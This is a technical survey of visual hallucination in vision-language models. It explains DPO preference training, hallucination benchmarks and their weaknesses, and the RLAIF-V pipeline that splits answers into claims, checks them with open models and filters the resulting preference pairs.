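# Claim-by-claim checking with open models to reduce visual hallucination in vision-language models

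## Background: visual hallucination, preference training and how both are measured

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, describe the usual design as a vision encoder that turns the image into numbers, a large language model that writes the answer, and a network that connects the two. Developers train the encoder and the language model separately, align them on captioned pictures, and then tune the combined model on instructions and questions about images.

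Vision-language models often describe things that are not in the picture. A visual hallucination is content in an answer that the image contradicts or does not support. In one remedy, a language model splits each answer into atomic claims (short statements of one fact), and an openly available model or vision tool checks each claim against the image. The vision-language model then trains on pairs of answers in which one has fewer rejected claims. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a pipeline, built entirely from open models. Whether this remedy appears to work depends a good deal on how one counts errors.

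### Kinds of hallucination

Suppose a photograph shows a white mug to the left of a laptop and nothing else. A model describes it as "a blue mug to the right of a laptop, with a lamp behind them". The lamp is an object error, because there is no lamp. "Blue" is an attribute error. "To the right" is a relation error, because both objects exist but the model has their positions wrong.

Researchers categorize hallucinations differently. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, count numbers and actions as attributes, along with colour and shape, and the only relation they include is direct contact between two objects. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, had people correct one model's answers and sorted the corrections by type: 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions, with the rest miscellaneous. The shares would differ for another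 model, but a method that looked only at objects would have missed more than half of these mistakes.

Hallucinations also differ in their causes. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes language hallucination, where a model draws its conclusion without the visual input, from visual illusion, where it misinterprets what is there. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) found evidence of the first kind in older captioning systems. One system added a fork to its description of a plate of broccoli, and a language model with no access to the picture also predicted "fork" at the same point in the sentence. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in vision-language models on COCO, a large set of everyday photographs labelled with 80 classes of object. Roughly half of the objects that the models hallucinated in an image came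 from the ten most frequent classes. This matters when one model checks another, because two models with similar training may hallucinate the same object.

Leaving things out is a separate failure from hallucination. Rohrbach and colleagues point out that a caption is a summary, so nobody expects it to list everything. But an answer that mentions almost nothing will contain almost no hallucinations, so a hallucination rate means little without some measure of coverage, which is how much of the image's content the answer mentions.

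### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same image and prompt, with a mark on the better one. The older way of learning from such pairs has two stages. Developers fit a reward model that gives preferred answers higher scores, and then use reinforcement learning to push the policy model (the model in training) towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, did away with the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, minimises this loss:

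$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w)-h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

- $x$ is the input, here the image together with the prompt.
- $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the other one.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy model gives to answer $y$.
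- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy model from before training.
- $h(y)$ is the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities. It is positive if training has made answer $y$ more likely and negative if training has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy model to the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

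The formula follows from the two-stage method by a change of variables. For a reward $r(x,y)$ and a drift penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy is $\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)/Z(x)$, where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x))+\beta\log Z(x)$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, the probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. The $Z$ term depends only on $x$, so it cancels in the difference, leaving the expression inside the loss. After DPO training, the log ratio between the model's probabilities and the reference model's can therefore be used as a reward to score any answer.

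Before the first update the two models are identical, so $h$ is 0 for both answers and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the pair's loss to about 0.626. Each step raises the probability of $y_w$ relative to $y_l$, most strongly for pairs that the model's implicit reward still ranks in the wrong order.

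The loss does not encode why one answer is better. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues divide the differences between two answers into the behaviour to be taught, shallow regularities that happen to accompany the preferred label (such as certain words), and variation in phrasing. The model can learn the shallow regularities. If the preferred answers tend to be shorter, for instance, it may learn to be brief as well as, or instead of, truthful.

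### Who supplied the labels

At first, people compared the answers. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, collected 10,000 human comparisons for about $3,000 and used them to train a model called LLaVA-RLHF. Crowdworkers were told to choose the answer with fewer hallucinations, and to consider helpfulness only when neither answer hallucinated. The training followed the older two-stage route and had two problems. The reward model was built from a vision-language model that itself hallucinated, and it sometimes missed invented content. The policy model also learned to write longer answers because they earned higher rewards. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model human-written captions of the image as extra evidence and added a penalty for length.

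In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues asked annotators to rewrite the wrong segments of an answer instead of ranking two answers. Long answers each have their own merits and mistakes, so annotators often cannot agree on which is better overall. The original and corrected answers form a preference pair that differs mainly where the facts were wrong. They collected corrections for 1,400 prompts, and the corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Their variant of DPO gives extra weight to the words in the corrected segments and divides by the weighted length, so that long answers gain no advantage.

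Correction by hand is slow, and the later VLFeedback dataset instead used judgments from a commercial model, GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues object that GPT-4V was expensive to query and that copying a stronger model's judgments does not show how to get good labels from models of ordinary ability.

Papers in this literature often compare models with GPT-4V, which dates from 2023. Newer models have long surpassed it. An open model that beat GPT-4V in 2024 therefore outperformed a leading commercial system of the time, but this doesn't show that it matches current ones.

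### Benchmarks that count objects

The oldest automatic measure still in wide use is CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), from Rohrbach and colleagues. It has two forms:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{|\text{hallucinated objects}|}{|\text{all objects mentioned}|}\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{|\text{sentences with a hallucinated object}|}{|\text{all sentences}|}$$

A script picks out the nouns in a caption, maps synonyms to the 80 COCO classes ("player" becomes "person") and compares the resulting objects with those named in COCO's labels and human-written captions for the image.

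Object HalBench applies the same idea to detailed descriptions. The version in *RLHF-V* uses eight different prompts to make the result more stable. The answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one hallucinated object, and the mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that are hallucinations. If two answers name five objects each and the only hallucination is a bench in one answer, the answer-level rate is 50% and the mention-level rate is 10%.

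CHAIR misses hallucinated objects outside the 80 COCO classes and all errors of attribute or relation. It would find none of the three mistakes in the description of the mug above, because "lamp" is not a COCO class. The measure also depends on the prompt. Li and colleagues compared a request for "a short caption" with one for "a brief description"; the second doubled the CHAIR values for some models and changed the ranking of some. Researchers still use CHAIR; for example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses it with a request to describe the image in detail and a limit of 512 tokens (word pieces). CHAIR values from two papers are comparable only if the prompts and length limits match.

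AMBER, by Wang and colleagues, is a broader benchmark. Its annotators labelled 1,004 images with 337 object classes and listed absent objects that a model might well hallucinate. One part of the benchmark asks the model to describe an image and scores the description on CHAIR and on Cover, the fraction of the image's annotated objects that the description mentions. When Wang and colleagues cut answers off at different lengths, the longer answers had both higher coverage and more hallucination. If hallucination and coverage both fall, the model may therefore only be giving shorter answers.

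The other part of AMBER consists of 14,216 yes/no questions: 4,924 about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. Only this part tests attributes and relations, so AMBER does not measure how often a model gets them wrong in free description. All the existence questions are about absent objects, so a model that always answered "no" would get every one right. Overall accuracy guards against this because it includes questions whose answer is "yes". The noun-finding script also sometimes makes mistakes, such as counting the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object. *RLAIF-V* reports results only for the yes/no part, so it gives no figure for Cover.

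### Benchmarks made of yes/no questions

POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), by Li and colleagues, consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Each of 500 COCO images gets six questions, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. In the random setting, the absent objects are chosen at random; in the popular setting, they come from the most frequent classes in the dataset; and in the adversarial setting, they come from classes that often occur together with the objects in the image. Each setting has 3,000 questions, and the main score is F1, which combines precision and recall.

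POPE covers objects only, and many of its labels are wrong. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) rechecked the labels for all 500 images. Of the questions labeled "yes", 9.3% were mislabeled and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of those labeled "no". With the corrected labels, some models fell from near the top of the F1 ranking to the bottom. Label errors also affected the results in *SpecLook* (2026), whose method answers some questions after a single view of the image. Under the original labels, 234 of those answers were wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of the 234 were right and another 41 were excluded because their questions were ambiguous.

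The other weakness is a bias towards one answer. In *Measuring the Measurers*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested benchmarks much as psychologists test questionnaires, using 20 versions of nine open models. POPE scores from two runs correlated almost perfectly (0.9996). Negating the questions, which flipped the right answers, reduced the correlation with the original scores to 0.36, and AMBER's yes/no part did no better. Some models lean towards "yes" and others towards "no", whatever the question. Li and colleagues had called POPE stable under rewording after trying only rewordings that kept the answer the same, on a single model that said "yes" to nearly everything.

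HallusionBench, by Guan and colleagues, has 1,129 yes/no questions and 346 images, including 181 that human editors altered. It asks the same question about an original image and an edited one, often with different right answers. A model earns credit for a question only if it is right on every version, so a habit of saying "yes" gains little. However, many of the questions concern charts, maps, mathematics and optical illusions. A low score may therefore reflect weak reasoning, and it is a poor guide to how often the model mentions absent objects when it describes a scene.

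### Benchmarks that judge free answers

Sun and colleagues built MMHal-Bench along with LLaVA-RLHF. Its 96 open-ended questions cover eight types, including counting, spatial relations and absent objects, and were chosen to make an early LLaVA model hallucinate. GPT-4 grades the answers without seeing the image, using a list of the objects in the image and a reference answer written by a person. They report that GPT-4 agreed with people in 94% of cases on whether an answer contained a hallucination, though they checked this on only two models. They also concede that short or evasive answers can score well.

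Other researchers trust the grading less. Yan and colleagues, who used the later GPT-4o as judge, found a correlation of 0.75 between MMHal-Bench scores and human evaluation. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not reliably spot hallucinations from such incomplete notes, and had people determine the hallucination rate instead. *RLAIF-V* used GPT-4 as the judge again. An MMHal-Bench hallucination rate can therefore come from human judgments in one paper and from GPT-4 in another, even when both papers give it the same heading.

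MHumanEval, also from *RLHF-V*, uses human annotators to mark the hallucinated segments in answers to 146 prompts, 50 from Object HalBench and 96 from MMHal-Bench. Human judgment makes it the most direct measure of the group, and it covers every type of error. The usual metric is the share of answers with any hallucination, so an answer with one error counts the same as an answer with five. With only 146 prompts, a share near one half has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

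RLAIF-V introduced RefoMB (Reliable Free-format Multimodal Benchmark), which has 120 images with three instructions each. The 360 instructions are split into a development set of 99 and a test set of 261, and the tasks range from reading text to creative writing and reasoning about time. GPT-4 again judges without seeing the image, but here it works from a written description that averages 706 words. To produce each description, GPT-4V described the image in response to six prompts and GPT-4 merged the results. People then added details and corrected errors over at least three rounds, and at least two graduate students verified the text. GPT-4 compares the answer under test with GPT-4V's answer to the same instruction, once for trustworthiness (which has fewer hallucinations) and once for overall helpfulness, and the score is a win rate.

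In a sample of 100 such verdicts, people agreed with 96, compared with 85 of 100 for MMHal-Bench. The long descriptions probably help, but the annotators saw each verdict and marked it "agree" or "disagree", which is a weaker test than judging the pair independently. If GPT-4V overlooked an object in the draft and no annotator added it, the description omits it, and the judge may count a correct mention of it as a hallucination. Because the opponent is always GPT-4V, two models that both beat it nearly every time get nearly the same score, even if one is much better than the other.

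## How the RLAIF-V pipeline turns answers into training pairs

Yu and colleagues posted *RLAIF-V* in May 2024 and published it at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, in June 2025. They wanted preference labels from open models instead of GPT-4V, but open models at the time were poor at judging a long answer as a whole. A paragraph may contain a dozen statements, two of them wrong, and its layout and phrasing make the wrong ones harder to find. So they had the checker answer one yes/no question about one picture at a time. The other steps prepare those questions or add up the replies.

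### Sampling answers under the same conditions

The policy model first writes several answers to each instruction, using the same image, prompt and sampling settings but a different random seed each time. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, so a new seed usually gives a different answer with different mistakes.

Sampling answers under the same conditions leaves fewer superficial patterns for DPO to learn. If the preferred answers came from GPT-4V and the others from LLaVA, the policy model could lower its loss just by imitating GPT-4V's vocabulary and layout. Answers from one model and one prompt have the same style on average, so accuracy accounts for more of the difference within a pair.

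However, labelling can reintroduce a stylistic difference in length. Short answers contain fewer claims, so fewer tend to be rejected. Preferred answers will therefore tend to be short, even though all the candidates came from the same distribution. Yu and colleagues later address this with a length filter.

The policy model's own answers also contain its own mistakes, which may differ from those of other models. Yu and colleagues compared several models' scores on the eight question types of MMHal-Bench. LLaVA 1.0 and Muffin, two models that together wrote 67.5% of the answers in the older RLHF-V dataset, had scores that correlated at −0.08 and −0.09 with those of LLaVA 1.5. LLaVA 1.5 therefore did not particularly struggle with the question types that the two older models found hard, and training on corrections of their mistakes may have helped it little. This evidence is weak because each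 type has only 12 questions on average and a correlation over eight numbers is very imprecise.

In *MiniCPM-V*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2024) applied the same procedure to small models meant for phones, sampling ten answers per instruction, which gives 45 possible pairs. They sampled at a high temperature, which makes less likely words more common and so makes the answers more varied.

### From an answer to a list of questions

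A language model then splits each answer into atomic claims. Yu and colleagues give it both the question and the answer, and instruct it to rewrite the facts in them as self-contained sentences, leaving out opinions and subjective statements. It needs the question because a short answer may not make sense alone. If someone asks "What colour is the bus?" and the vision-language model answers "Red", the answer cannot be checked by itself, but combined with the question it becomes "The bus is red." A remark such as "It looks like a pleasant place to work" should produce no claim.

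As a side effect, the splitter may extract facts that were already in the question. For "What is the man in the red hat holding?", one claim could be that the man has a red hat. This does little harm if the splitter does it consistently, because every candidate answer then gets the same extra claim and the same verdict on it, so the order of the answers doesn't change.

Claims that rest on background knowledge are harder to handle. A model shown a picture of the Eiffel Tower may write that the tower opened in 1889. This is a factual claim rather than an opinion, but a photograph can't confirm it. The instruction doesn't exclude such claims, so the checker may have to rely more on its training than on the image to judge them. They probably occur, because some of the training questions come from OKVQA, a dataset whose questions require outside knowledge.

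A second prompt turns each claim into a yes/no question, so "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" The prompt tells the model not to change the tense or add content, and to keep any negative word in the claim. If the model dropped the "no" from the true claim "There are no people on the beach," the question would be "Are there people on the beach?" The correct reply would then be "no", and the pipeline would reject a true claim.

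Keeping the negative word can make the question awkward and ambiguous. If the question is "Are there no people on the beach?", both "yes" and "no" can mean that the beach is empty. Yan and colleagues found that models' scores on POPE changed a great deal when the questions were negated. The checker's verdicts are therefore probably less reliable for negative claims, though most claims in a description say that something is present.

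Both jobs use only text, not the image. Yu and colleagues collected about 2,000 examples of each job from Llama 3 70B, a large open language model from Meta, and trained the much smaller Llama 3 8B on them. On a machine with eight A100 processors, collecting the examples took 1.2 hours and training took half an hour. The small model could then process every answer with little compute. FGAIF, a method from the same period, used ChatGPT for the splitting, so it depended on a commercial system.

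### The checker's probabilities and the score

The checker receives the image and one question. Yu and colleagues don't have it write out a verdict. They read off the probabilities that it assigns to the possible replies, and from these they compute the rejection count and the score of the answer:

$$n_{\text{rej}}(y)=\#\{\,j : p_{\text{no}}(c_j)>p_{\text{yes}}(c_j)\,\},\qquad S(y)=-\,n_{\text{rej}}(y)$$

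- $y$ is the answer, and $c_1,\dots,c_m$ are its $m$ claims.
- $p_{\text{yes}}(c_j)$ is the probability that the checker replies "Yes" or "yes" to the question made from claim $c_j$.
- $p_{\text{no}}(c_j)$ is the probability that it replies "No" or "no".
- $\#$ stands for the number of claims that meet the condition.
- $S(y)$ is the score of the answer. The best possible score is 0, which means that the checker rejected nothing.

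The probabilities of "yes" and "no" need not add up to one, because the model also assigns some probability to other words. A claim counts as one rejection whenever "no" is more probable than "yes", so a claim with 0.49 for "no" and 0.47 for "yes" counts the same as one with 0.98 for "no". The first version of the paper also reports results for averaging $p_{\text{yes}}$ over all the claims, which keeps the degree of confidence, but counting rejections gave better pairs.

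Counting also treats all errors as equally serious, so an answer loses one point for an invented person and one point for a wrong shade of blue. A single mistake can also lose several points, because an invented dog that is "brown" and "asleep on the rug" may produce three false claims.

A checker that answers "yes" too often misses false claims in all the candidate answers. Answers that should have different scores then tie more often, and tied answers form no pair. So a general bias towards "yes" reduces the amount of training data but has less effect on the accuracy of the remaining labels. Wrong labels come mainly from uneven errors, such as when the checker accepts a false claim that appears in only one of the two answers.

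### A worked example

Take again the photograph of a white mug to the left of a laptop, and suppose that the laptop is open. The prompt is a request to describe the image, and the policy model writes these three answers:

- Answer A: "A white mug stands to the left of an open laptop, with a lamp behind them. It looks like a pleasant place to work."
- Answer B: "A blue mug stands to the right of an open laptop, with a lamp behind them. The scene feels calm and orderly."
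- Answer C: "A white mug stands next to an open laptop."

The splitter discards the second sentence of A and of B as opinion. The remaining claims lead to seven different questions. The probabilities below are invented.

| Question for the checker | In answers | "Yes" | "No" | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mug white? | A, C | 0.93 | 0.04 | No |
| Is the mug blue? | B | 0.06 | 0.91 | Yes |
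| Is the mug to the left of the laptop? | A | 0.71 | 0.25 | No |
| Is the mug to the right of the laptop? | B | 0.50 | 0.46 | No |
| Is the mug next to the laptop? | C | 0.90 | 0.07 | No |
| Is the laptop open? | A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.03 | No |
| Is there a lamp behind the mug and the laptop? | A, B | 0.22 | 0.74 | Yes |

Answer A has one rejected claim and scores −1. Answer B has two and scores −2. Answer C has none and scores 0. This gives three possible pairs, with C preferred to A, C preferred to B, and A preferred to B.

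In this example, the checker wrongly accepted that the mug is to the right of the laptop, even though it had also accepted that the mug is to the left. It answers each question separately, and no later step looks for contradictions. B contains three errors, but its score reflects only two. The answers are still in the correct order, though, and DPO uses only the order.

Training on the pair where A is preferred to B raises the probability of A relative to B. Both answers contain the invented lamp, so this pair does little to discourage it. The model mostly learns the mug's colour and position from this pair, and it can learn about the lamp from the pairs with C.

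The score doesn't measure how detailed an answer is. Answer C has nine words to A's 24 and doesn't say which side of the laptop the mug is on. An answer with no factual claims would also score 0.

### Counting rejected claims or taking their share

Yu and colleagues could instead have scored each answer by the proportion of its claims that the checker rejects, $n_{\text{rej}}/m$. This would give the same order in the example above, but the two rules can disagree when answers differ in length. Suppose the checker rejects 2 of the 10 claims in a first answer and 1 of the 4 claims in a second. The second answer is better by count, with one rejected claim against two, but the first is better by proportion, at 20% against 25%.

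Neither rule is obviously right. The first answer contains eight accepted facts, compared with three in the second, but it also contains twice as many falsehoods. The choice of rule matters because the policy model will learn to produce the kind of answer the rule favors.

Suppose a model could add one more claim to its answer, and the checker would reject this claim with probability $q$. If answers are scored by the number of rejected claims, adding the claim changes the expected score by $-q$. Adding a claim can never raise the expected score, and leaving out a doubtful one always does. If answers are scored by the proportion of rejected claims, an answer with $k$ rejected claims out of $m$ goes from $k/m$ to an expected $(k+q)/(m+1)$. This is an improvement whenever $q<k/m$, so adding a claim helps if its chance of rejection is lower than the answer's current proportion of rejected claims.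 For example, an answer with 1 rejected claim out of 4 could add six obviously true claims about the picture and reach 1 out of 10 without correcting anything.

Counting errors therefore favours answers that say less, while using the proportion of errors encourages padding. Yu and colleagues tried both methods and chose counting. People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs built by counting and 83.3% of those built by proportion, and the model trained on the counting pairs also hallucinated less. The agreement figures may favour counting somewhat, since people comparing two answers for hallucinations are likely to count errors too.

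### Which pairs reach the training set

Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, and the one with fewer rejected claims is the preferred answer. Yu and colleagues keep at most two randomly drawn pairs per instruction to reduce the amount of training, and report that this lowers performance only slightly. The limit also stops a few instructions from dominating the data. A request for a long description may produce ten answers with ten different scores, which would make 45 pairs, while a simple question that the model always gets right produces none.

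Pairs are drawn at random, regardless of how much their counts of rejected claims differ. A pair with 0 and 1 rejected claims is as likely to be selected as a pair with 0 and 6, but it is more likely to be mislabeled, because a single mistake by the checker can create the difference.

The last step before training is the length filter. Yu and colleagues drop pairs in which the preferred answer is too short, until the average lengths of the preferred and rejected answers differ by less than one word. Suppose there were five pairs, with preferred answers that were 15, 13 and 1 words shorter than the rejected ones in three pairs, and 1 and 2 words longer in the other two. The preferred answers would be 5.2 words shorter on average. Without the first two pairs, they would be about 0.7 words longer, which is within the limit.

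In the worked example, the filter would probably remove both pairs that contain Answer C, although C is the only answer without an error. Yu and colleagues accept this loss of information so that the model doesn't simply learn to be brief.

The filter works on average length, so the two answers in a pair can still differ a good deal in length. It also counts words, not claims. Answers A and B each contain a sentence of opinion, which adds to the length but can't add to the rejection count. A model could therefore satisfy the filter and still learn to replace facts with impressions. Detecting this would require a measure of coverage.

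### Four rounds of training

DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs, so as training changes the model, the answers in those pairs become less like the ones it now gives. This problem is called distribution shift. If the first pairs teach the model to stop inventing lamps, for example, it learns little from more pairs about lamps, while other mistakes, perhaps ones that were rare at the start, are missing from the data.

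Yu and colleagues therefore collect new pairs several times. Write $M_i$ for the policy model at the start of round $i$. A round then has these steps:

1. Select 4,000 instructions, each with its image.
2. Sample several answers to each instruction from $M_i$.
3. Split the answers, check the claims, and build the set of pairs $D_i$ from the scores.
4. Train $M_i$ on $D_i$ with DPO. The result is $M_{i+1}$, which writes the answers in the next round.

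RLAIF-V runs four rounds, using 16,000 instructions in all and producing at most 32,000 pairs. The real number must be lower, because some instructions produce only ties and the length filter removes others. In each round the model goes through the pairs four times, in batches of eight, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$. This low learning rate keeps each update small, which suits adjusting a finished model without damaging its other abilities.

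The checker doesn't change between rounds, so all the scores use the same standard, but its systematic errors also persist. If it always accepts a certain kind of false claim, no round will produce pairs that discourage it. The policy model may even drift towards such claims, because they don't lower an answer's score.

Repeating the process over four rounds also weakens DPO's limit on drift from the original model. If each round uses $M_i$ as its reference model, the loss limits only how far the model moves within that round.

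The instructions come from seven datasets, and Yu and colleagues chose them for variety:

- MSCOCO, the collection behind CHAIR and POPE
- ShareGPT-4V, a set of images with detailed captions
- MovieNet, which has material from films
- Google Landmarks v2, which has pictures of well-known places
- VQA v2, with general questions about images
- OKVQA, with questions that need outside knowledge
- TextVQA, with questions about text in images

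*RLAIF-V* also added *RLHF-V*'s prompts for long image descriptions. A description may contain many claims, but the answer to a short question often contains only one. An answer with one claim scores either 0 or −1, and a pair consists of one answer that the checker accepts and one that it rejects.

### The two settings and what they cost

Yu and colleagues ran the pipeline in two settings. In the first, the policy model is LLaVA 1.5, with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the checker is the 34-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT built on the language model Nous-Hermes-2-Yi-34B. In the second, OmniLMM, with 12 billion parameters, is both policy model and checker, to represent the case where no stronger model is available. The checker is a version of OmniLMM that was not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, so human preference labels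 don't influence the checking.

| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model | LLaVA 1.5 7B | OmniLMM 12B |
| Checker | LLaVA-NeXT 34B | OmniLMM 12B |
| Collecting the data | 48 hours | 50 hours |
| Training | 6 hours | 8 hours |

All the times are for one machine with eight A100s, so data collection took 384 and 400 processor-hours and training took 48 and 64. Collecting the pairs took six to eight times as long as training on them. The pipeline splits every answer into claims and checks them, but if the model writes ten answers to an instruction and at most two pairs survive, at least six of the ten go unused. Checking a single claim takes little processing, however, because the checker needs to compute only the first word of its reply.

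The pipeline takes almost no human time, which is its main practical difference from *RLHF-V*. To train a new policy model, a developer can run the pipeline again on that model's own answers.

In human evaluation on MHumanEval, the two checkers, LLaVA-NeXT and OmniLMM, hallucinated in 53.4% and 52.7% of their own answers, compared with 67.1% for LLaVA 1.5. The method therefore relies on models being better at checking a claim than at writing a description. One plausible reason they would be is that a checker asked "Is there a fork?" isn't given the sentence that led the captioning system to add a fork to the plate of broccoli.

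This argument covers mistakes that come from language habits, but not mistakes of perception. If OmniLMM can't distinguish a cat from a small dog in a blurry photograph, it will probably name the wrong animal and then confirm it when asked. The first setting is less prone to this because the checker is a different, larger model, though the two LLaVA models come from the same family and may share some errors.

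### Later uses of the same steps

Yao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *RLAIF-V*, soon made the procedure the third and last training phase for their models small enough to run on a phone, after general training on images with text and fine-tuning on questions and instructions. They used 6,000 pairs from 3,000 images, far fewer than the maximum of 32,000 in the original experiments. OmniLMM 12B checked the claims for MiniCPM-V 2.0, which has 2.8 billion parameters, and LLaVA-NeXT 34B checked them for MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which has 8.5 billion. Each checker had at least four times as many parameters as the policy model, so the training followed the first setting rather than the self-checking one.

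A year later, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, kept the same sequence of sampling under fixed conditions, checking claims and training with DPO, and extended it to video. Before training the model to reason at length, they also checked the example solutions claim by claim. They used these checks as one of several filters on that data, not to build preference pairs.

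## Tests of the first step: splitting an answer into checkable claims

The checker can judge only the claims it receives, so an answer loses no points for a false statement the splitter leaves out and two points for one it writes twice. Several groups have built splitters for text about images, and a few had people check the results.

### Ways of splitting

One well-documented splitter is part of *FAITHSCORE* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2023), a measure of how much of an answer the image supports. The splitter first cuts an answer into sub-sentences at the punctuation marks. ChatGPT labels each one as descriptive or analytical, and the splitter keeps only the descriptive ones. Nearly half of the sub-sentences in the paper's annotated answers were analytical. ChatGPT then extracts five kinds of fact from the descriptive sub-sentences: entities, relations, colours, counts and other attributes.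 The score is the share of these facts that a vision model accepts.

The prompt shows ChatGPT how to split "a red velvet couch with a cat lying on it" into five facts: there is a couch, there is a cat, a cat is lying on a couch, there is a red couch, and there is a velvet couch.

Jing and colleagues also report a coarser score, the share of descriptive sub-sentences that contain no error. The size of the unit affected the ranking of six models they tested on the same questions. LLaVA came second when they counted facts and fourth when they counted sub-sentences.

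A third approach turns the text into a scene graph, which lists the objects and attaches attributes and relations to them. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (2024) builds the graph from grammar alone, using spaCy, a language-processing library, to find which words depend on which. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead. Both methods test image generators, so they split a prompt rather than an answer, but the splitting problem is much the same. Cho and colleagues also record which questions depend on others, so their checker skips "Is the motorcycle blue?" when the answer to "Is there a motorcycle?" is no.

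Take the sentence "A black dog is chasing two white birds, which are probably gulls." Splitting it by hand according to FaithScore's rules and those of Cho and colleagues gives roughly these lists:

| | FaithScore | Scene graph |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | There is a dog. There are birds. | Is there a dog? Are there birds? |
| Attributes | There is a black dog. There are white birds. | Is the dog black? Are the birds white? Are the birds gulls? |
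| Number | There are two birds. | Are there two birds? |
| Relation | A dog is chasing birds. | Is the dog chasing the birds? |

FaithScore's filter drops "which are probably gulls" as analysis, while the scene graph has no such filter. The two methods differ more when something is false. Suppose the photograph shows the black dog chasing a ball, with no birds. FaithScore's list then contains four false claims. With the scene graph, the checker finds that there are no birds and skips the other questions about them, so it records only one rejection. *FIHA* (2024), a hallucination test for vision-language models, uses the same kind of graph but counts every dependent question as wrong, which would give five errors here.

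If a pipeline ranks answers by how many claims it rejects, the choice among these rules can change which answer wins. Suppose a second answer invents a car and a bench and gives no details about either, so it has two false claims under every rule. It beats the answer about the birds under FaithScore's split but loses to it under the skipping rule.

### How often splitters go wrong

ChatGPT's labels in FaithScore matched the annotators' for 90.7% of 1,382 sub-sentences, compared with 69.8% for the small open model LLaMA-7B. Answers averaged 7.7 sub-sentences, so ChatGPT mislabelled about seven sub-sentences in every ten answers. It was more reliable at extracting facts, and invented only 2% of them in a sample of 100 cases.

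Later open models split short text well. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds, 2026) compared three splitters on 100 sentences, and one of the three researchers judged the output. Qwen2.5-32B added nothing in 98 cases and left nothing out in 96. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model that RLAIF-V fine-tunes as its splitter, added nothing in 95 and left nothing out in 88. More than nine in ten sentences in this dataset contain just one or two facts, so a splitter would have many more chances to miss something in a paragraph-long description. However, Yu and colleagues trained the RLAIF-V splitter on a larger model's output, which may have made it more thorough.

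*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4.1's claims with human ones on 300 samples. Averaged across images, video and audio, GPT-4.1 covered 92% of the human claims with a redundancy of 1.15, which presumably means 15% more claims than necessary. For images alone, coverage was 96% and redundancy 1.08. Image descriptions in the benchmark contain 4.2 claims on average, so at 96% coverage about one description in six would have a claim missing.

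People also split text differently, so a mismatch with a human list isn't always an error. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), which concerns ordinary text, ChatGPT and the annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more. Cho and colleagues had experts review the questions for 30 prompts. The questions covered everything in the experts' own lists, but 7.8% of the questions matched nothing there. Some of these mismatches were only differences in detail, such as asking about two wheels together or separately.

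Small splitting errors may have little effect on an average score. *VetScore* (2026), a study of veterinary text, found problems in 11 of 120 splits, and correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. Preference pairs are more sensitive, because if two answers are compared by their number of rejected claims, a single omission can hide a one-claim difference or create a false difference.

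Jing and colleagues also tested the whole procedure against human judgment. Annotators corrected the claims ChatGPT had extracted, marked the false ones and graded each answer from 1 to 5. FaithScore correlated with these grades at 0.48, compared with 0.20 for SPICE, an older caption score, and 0.17 for CHAIR. The comparison somewhat favours FaithScore because the grading scale was based on the share of false claims.

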